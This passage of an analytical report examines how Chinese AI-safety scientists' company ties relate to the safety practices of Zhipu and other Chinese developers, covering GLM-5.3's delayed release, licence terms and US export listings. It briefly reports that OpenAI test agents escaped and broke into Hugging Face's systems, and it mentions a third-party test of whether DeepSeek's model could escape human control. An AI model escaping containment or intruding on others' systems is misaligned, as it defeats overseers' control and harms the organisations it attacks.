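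The August plan resembles the IDAIS statement from London even more closely. Zhipu's plan contained all four measures that the signatories had asked for in April 2026: delayed releases, early access for trusted defenders, identity checks and monitoring. The match is less striking because Anthropic had offered the same four things. Its Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early access to Mythos, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Baptista and Chen noticed that Zhipu's announcement echoed its language. A company is more likely to copy a rival's launch than a declaration by scientists, especially when it wants customers to compare the two products. GLM-5.2 had none of these features, although it came out two months after the London meeting.

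Competition gave Zhipu reasons both to release GLM-5.3's weights and to delay releasing them. Zhipu presented the model as an open answer to Mythos, so it had to publish the weights soon. But announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release immediately is effective advertising. Anthropic had already attracted enormous attention with a restricted model, and GLM-5.3 scored just ahead of the American models at finding flaws, though well behind them at exploiting those flaws.

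Zhipu's stock-market listing gave it a reason to hurry. Its shares had risen by more than 2,000% between January and late June, largely on enthusiasm for GLM-5.2, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. By 17 July the company was worth $65 billion on CAISI's figures, about half its value at the June peak. Shareholders who had just lost that much would want another success quickly. The shares fell by 3.6% on the day Zhipu announced both GLM-5.3 and the delay, so the fall can't be attributed to either. Zhipu still went ahead with a short delay, which is mildly to its credit. It released the weights three days before it reported its half-year results.

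Regulation is a weaker explanation in August than it would be later. The new ethics rules had applied since April, so they covered both models. Beijing's revised AI safety framework, which adds loss of control to the official list of risks, came out only in September. A Chinese model that is good at breaking into browsers also endangers Chinese computers, so officials may have spoken privately with Zhipu over the summer. There would be no public record of such a conversation.

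#### What the delay changed

Zhipu said at the start that the delay would last two weeks. If a test can stop a release, the length of the delay cannot be fixed in advance, because a bad result would mean more work or no release at all. Zhipu might have extended the delay if its testers had found something alarming, but it never announced what findings would have led it to do so. The delay looks more like a safety check added to a launch schedule than a release decision that depended on the check's result.

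The two-week evaluation also benefited people outside the company. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes it as work with vetted security partners, who could look for flaws and fix them before everyone else had the model. Two weeks is enough time to repair a few important programs, but far too little for the rest of the internet. Three days into the evaluation, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with skills like these would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He had a commercial interest in saying so, but he also had some relevant experience, because OpenAI's own test agents had recently escaped and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

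Zhipu also changed the licence, which is not the permissive MIT licence (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Under its terms, an organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must undergo a security review before offering the model to outside customers, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The clause would make commercial sense even without any ties to IDAIS, because the companies that need a review are the cloud giants that might otherwise sell Zhipu's model more cheaply than Zhipu does. There is also a safety argument for starting with large cloud companies, since they serve many users, but a criminal with a few rented servers needs no review.

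After 28 August, the verified-user programme could protect only the version on Zhipu's servers. The model card later showed about 410,000 downloads in one month. Zhang Peng and Tang have endorsed statements that set strict conditions on dangerous models. Their company waited two weeks, involved some partners and added a licence clause, then released such a model in a form that nobody can recall. These precautions went beyond what any Chinese developer had publicly done before, but fell far short of the conditions in the statements.

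### The other companies catch up

By the end of 2026, Zhipu no longer stood out. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) lists several steps that Chinese companies took within a few weeks. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its new flagship closed.

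Several of these steps go further than Zhipu's. Removing an ability affects customers permanently, while a two-week wait only delays them. DeepSeek's test addresses loss of control, the central danger in the IDAIS statements, and Zhipu has no known equivalent. No founder of DeepSeek signed any such statement. Liang Wenfeng can ignore outside shareholders almost completely, which may make it easier for him to pay for a test that could embarrass the company.

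Tencent is harder to judge because its Hy4 report could reflect its chief AI scientist's ties to either Tsinghua or OpenAI. Yao Shunyu graduated from Andrew Yao's programme at Tsinghua, but long system cards with outside evaluations are standard practice at OpenAI, where he worked before Tencent.

The five companies had very different ties but moved in the same direction in the same season, so the most likely causes are ones they shared. Their models had all become more dangerous. Officials had announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, and the September framework showed companies which risks Beijing now took seriously. Foreign governments were publishing test results about their products, and each company could see what the others had done. Moonshot decided to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro after two governments had reported that its predecessor would help with cyberattacks. Those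 reports gave it a more specific reason to act than anything a former professor is known to have said to Yang Zhilin.

Tang's position that autumn was still consistent with everything he had signed. He said that AI that improves itself will need international cooperation "so that we can guarantee the safety for not just one country". This is a demand on governments, and it leaves Zhipu free to continue its own plans for self-training models until governments agree.

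### What five companies can show

The comparison covers few companies, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a universal claim. MiniMax joined an international commitment and DeepSeek tested for loss of control, though neither had a signatory among its leaders, so a Chinese company does not need one to take either step. Zhipu had a signatory as chief executive and still missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, so having one in that position does not guarantee publication.

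Five companies are too few to show what usually happens, even if ties and safety practices matched much more closely than they do. If Zhipu and StepFun, the only two with a founder who signed, had also been the only two to publish safety frameworks, the match would be perfect. It would still turn up by chance 10% of the time, because there are ten ways to choose two companies out of five. No other yes-or-no split of five companies gives a lower figure, and researchers usually want one below 5% before they take a pattern seriously.

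Zhipu could also look good on at least one measure by chance. If one of the five companies stood out at random on each of five unrelated measures, Zhipu would stand out on at least one of them 67% of the time (1 − (4/5)⁵). Its early arrival in Seoul is less impressive given how many other things it could have been first at. The measures are related in practice, so the exact figure would differ, but the problem would remain.

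Zhipu also differs from the others in too many ways to isolate the effect of its ties. It is the oldest of the five, was the first to list, has Beijing government funds among its shareholders, and sells mainly to businesses and programmers. Any of these could make a company more careful about its reputation. All of them trace back in part to Tsinghua, so it may be impossible to find a similar company without the university connection.

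This evidence could easily miss a modest effect of these ties. CAISI's findings are consistent with Tang's opinions having made GLM-5.2 refuse a few more questions about pathogens, but also with a conscientious engineer having done so without ever reading an IDAIS statement. For the GLM-5.3 release, the most useful record would show who first proposed the two-week wait, and whether they did so before or after Zhipu saw the ExploitBench score.

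## Whether the ties carry company interests to the scientists

A tie that lets a scientist ask a company to withhold a model also gives the company influence over the scientist. A professor who owns shares in the company, or a laboratory that relies on its computers, may sign a milder statement, avoid criticising the company by name, or lend it a reputation it has not earned, even if nobody at the company asks for this.

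The suspicion that these ties carry company interests to the scientists assumes that a scientist has something to lose, expects a strict statement to put it at risk, and therefore signs a weaker text or keeps quiet. Borrowing a scientist's reputation requires far fewer assumptions, because it works even if the scientist is completely sincere. An executive gains more from appearing beside Yoshua Bengio on a demanding statement than on a bland one.

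### What the scientists have at stake

Tang Jie has by far the largest known financial interest. If he still owns about 5% of Zhipu, his shares were worth roughly HK$50 billion at the company's peak in June 2026. Zhang Ya-Qin's known directorships are at companies outside the frontier group, but ByteDance supplies computing power to his institute's joint laboratory. Yao and Xue have no known financial interest in a frontier company, so the argument does not apply to them unless they have an unreported one.

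Industry money is common in AI research, at least in North America. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla searched the CVs of computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for links to large technology companies. Of 33 who worked on AI ethics, 58% had received direct funding, and 32 had some financial link, counting past jobs and internships. The study covered no Chinese university and did not test whether the links changed what anyone wrote.

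The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, so no developer can fund an IDAIS meeting in the hope of influencing its conclusions. The policy does not cover participants' own income, and it allows donations from shareholders in AI companies.

In Venice, the IDAIS signatories, including Tang, applied a similar principle to research on checking developers' claims. They wanted "a wide range of governments and philanthropists" to fund this research so that it would stay independent. But later in the same text, they included corporations among those who should help create the research funds.

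### What the signatory lists disclose

The IDAIS lists give people's posts but have no separate entry for shares or other interests.

| Signatory | What IDAIS lists | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist of Zhipu, Tsinghua professor | His Zhipu shares |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua posts, former president of Baidu | His company directorships and, in Shanghai, the ByteDance laboratory |
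| Zhang HongJiang | Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Venture partner at Source Code Capital, an investment firm |
| Dan Hendrycks | Head of the Center for AI Safety, adviser to xAI and Scale AI | Nothing known |

Hendrycks's entry suggests that entries can include outside roles if a signatory mentions them. The Beijing list is inconsistent on this point. IDAIS describes Edward Tian as chairman of AsiaInfo Group but doesn't mention that Zhang Ya-Qin was a director of AsiaInfo Technologies.

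These ties do not appear to have been concealed. Horizon Robotics published Zhang's directorships in its prospectus, and WireScreen lists Zhang HongJiang's investment post, which he may have taken up after signing some of the statements. But the statements themselves mention neither. Medical journals routinely ask authors to declare shares and paid positions, and IDAIS could easily add a line doing the same to each signatory's entry.

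### Whether company signatures softened the demands

Frontier-company staff signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements but not the Oxford one, which allows a rough comparison. If their presence weakened the statements, Oxford's should be the strictest. On spending, it was no stricter than Beijing's. Signatories of both asked developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and two of the Beijing signatories worked for developers. The Venice statement, which Tang signed, dropped the figure but added safety cases.

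The treatment of open weights fits the suspicion better. The Oxford signatories specifically included open-source copies in their proposal for registering models. The main texts from Beijing and Venice in 2024, each signed by a founder of Zhipu, don't mention open-source or open-weight models. That omission suited Zhipu, which publishes model weights. The subject returned in London in 2026, when Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement that, in the text published by Tsinghua AIR, calls the safeguards on such models "fragile and routinely bypassed".

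The omission of open weights from the Beijing and Venice statements could also have innocent explanations. The London meeting dealt with misuse by outsiders, where open weights matter most, and the open models of 2024 were much less capable. Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have no known stake in a Chinese developer, also signed both statements. Tang accepted a Venice demand for automatic shutdown, which nobody can enforce on a downloaded model and which he would have had reason to oppose if he was guarding Zhipu's interests. The drafts of the two statements, with the participants' comments, could show who left open weights out and why.

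Signing even a strict statement is weak evidence that a scientist is independent of a company, because most of the demands would also bind the company's rivals. The statements also cannot show whether signatories go easy on Chinese companies, because the Beijing, Venice and London texts name no companies. Some signatories have judged named companies elsewhere. Russell and Zeng Yi helped grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's index, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, signed at Oxford and Shanghai. Zeng works in Beijing and the index gave DeepSeek a failing grade, so a scientist in China can evidently take part in a public assessment that fails a Chinese company. But sharing responsibility with other reviewers is safer than writing the criticism alone.

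Xue is a useful comparison because he has no known company tie. At Senator Bernie Sanders's panel in April 2026, he described China's approach as cooperation between government and industry rather than adversarial oversight, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). A developer would welcome that description. But Xue has spent years advising a government that wants its AI industry to grow. That work, which a search limited to company money would miss, explains his position at least as well as any private interest could.

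### What a company gains from being in the room

There is better evidence that institutions use safety work to defend their reputations. When the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, the company said it had always promoted AI development with the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Zhipu missed the deadline the following month for the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

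BAAI made a similar argument when the US added it to the Entity List in March. It pointed out that its research was public and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). The point about dialogues was true, since three of its current or former heads had signed IDAIS statements, but it did not address the American accusation, which concerned military work. The scientists who had met BAAI's leaders at Oxford, Beijing and Venice had unintentionally given it this defence.

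Chinese developers also openly want this kind of credit. In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, the companies call self-discipline "key to earning the trust of the global community". They also accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", a commitment outsiders can quote if a company falls short.

The best defence of inviting companies to sign is that signing makes them easier to hold to account. Because Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement, it is reasonable to ask what Zhipu spends on safety, whereas a company that has never signed anything can dismiss the question. But this only helps if someone asks. A company gets credit as soon as it signs, and it may never face embarrassment if it later breaks its promise.

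Defenders of the ties also argue that people from industry know what is feasible. For example, anyone who has trained a large model could estimate the cost of the data filtering proposed in London. But the Venice statement included the shutdown demand despite Tang's experience.

The last reply is that scientists without company ties might not be heard at all. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), trace China's AI safety association to a small group of scientists who began raising concerns in the late 2010s, and to prominent people who later joined foreign summits and statements. Their standing clearly mattered, but Xue reached ministers without shares or a board seat, so a scientist needs standing with the government more than a stake in a company. A scientist may still need a company tie to be heard by a founder such as Liang Wenfeng, who can ignore almost everyone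 else.

### How the ties look from Washington

American officials have added two institutions linked to the signatories to the Entity List, citing military reasons in both cases. They added Zhipu and nine related companies on 16 January 2025, accusing them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). They added BAAI on 25 March. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BAAI had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support the same modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

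The reasons given for the listings don't mention Tsinghua, IDAIS or any signatory. The listed addresses do show how close BAAI and Zhipu are, which are in Buildings 8 and 9 of the same Beijing complex. Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, which joined the list on the same day, is next door to BAAI. Its name looks like another translation of Innovation Zhiyuan, the company that exchanged technology for 5% of Zhipu in 2021. A professor who moves between a university, a state-backed laboratory and a start-up is useful to someone hoping to spread safety norms, but an export-control official may see a route by which restricted technology could reach the army.

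The listings require a licence to supply either institution with anything subject to American export rules, including chips, software and technical knowledge. Officials reviewing an application presume that they will refuse it. For BAAI, the requirement also covers certain foreign-made items. The committee of government departments that runs the list can add an institution by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so the Defense Department, which has a vote, can block a removal.

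The export rules generally don't apply to published information, or to the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. An American professor can therefore read a Zhipu paper, discuss published work with Tang at a conference or sign a statement with him. Anyone can download Zhipu's open weights, which is how the American government was able to test GLM-5.2 itself.

Some of the most useful material in safety research is too dangerous to publish, such as a set of questions that tests whether a model can help design a pathogen. Sharing an American version with Zhipu would probably require a licence, even if the purpose was to make Zhipu's next model safer.

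American officials have acknowledged that these listings hinder joint research. In the same notice that listed Zhipu, they removed three Indian nuclear organisations, partly to reduce barriers to scientific cooperation with India. Within a day of Zhipu's listing, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that it would damage cooperation with Chinese researchers.

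### Whether the listings kept anyone away

The first IDAIS meeting after the listings took place in Shanghai in July 2025, and nobody from Zhipu or BAAI signed. At earlier meetings, Zhipu had one signatory in Beijing and one in Venice, and BAAI had one at Oxford, three in Beijing and two in Venice.

The listings may not be the reason. Six of the eleven China-based signatories on IDAIS's Venice list did not sign in Shanghai. Tang, Zhang HongJiang and Wang Zhongyuan were from the listed institutions, but the other three, including Zeng, were not. If six of the eleven had dropped out at random, all three people from the listed institutions would have been among them about 12% of the time. The organisers may have invited more people from Shanghai, or lawyers on either side may have advised caution.

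The listings did not stop people at either institution from signing statements alongside Americans. Tang and Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, and Huang listed his BAAI post with his signature.

Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin do not work for either listed institution and have remained active abroad. About a year after the listings, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credited Yao and Zhang alongside Zeng. Yao and Zhang also went to the London meeting that April. WireScreen's list of leading figures in Chinese AI includes Yao, Xue and Zhang, and according to WireScreen, the United States had not personally sanctioned anyone on it.

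Politics may now be a bigger obstacle than export law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including scientists from China in his April panel, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* cited Tsinghua's Communist Party funding and the government-backed committee Xue chairs when it introduced him. Giving up every company tie would not have helped Xue with these critics, because they objected to his links with the state.

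Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that Xue and Zeng spoke anyway, joining online. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could develop safety technology and monitor risks together, and recognise each other's standards. If Zhipu or BAAI took part, their American partners would need a licence to share any controlled software or unpublished test, and officials would review applications with a presumption of denial.
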